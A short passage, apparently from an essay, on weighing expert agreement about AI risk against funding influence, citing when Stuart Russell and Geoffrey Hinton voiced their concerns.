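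Knowing how a belief spread can help a reader decide whose agreement to count, though it can't settle whether the belief is true. The opinion of a researcher whose salary depends on AI risk deserves somewhat less weight. Stuart Russell told Berger about his fears in February 2014, more than two years before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, so the grant can't be the reason for them. Geoffrey Hinton left a job at Google in 2023, citing the dangers of AI. Either could be wrong, and Russell had been in touch with the community worried about AI before he spoke to Berger, but their agreement is harder to attribute to the donors' money.
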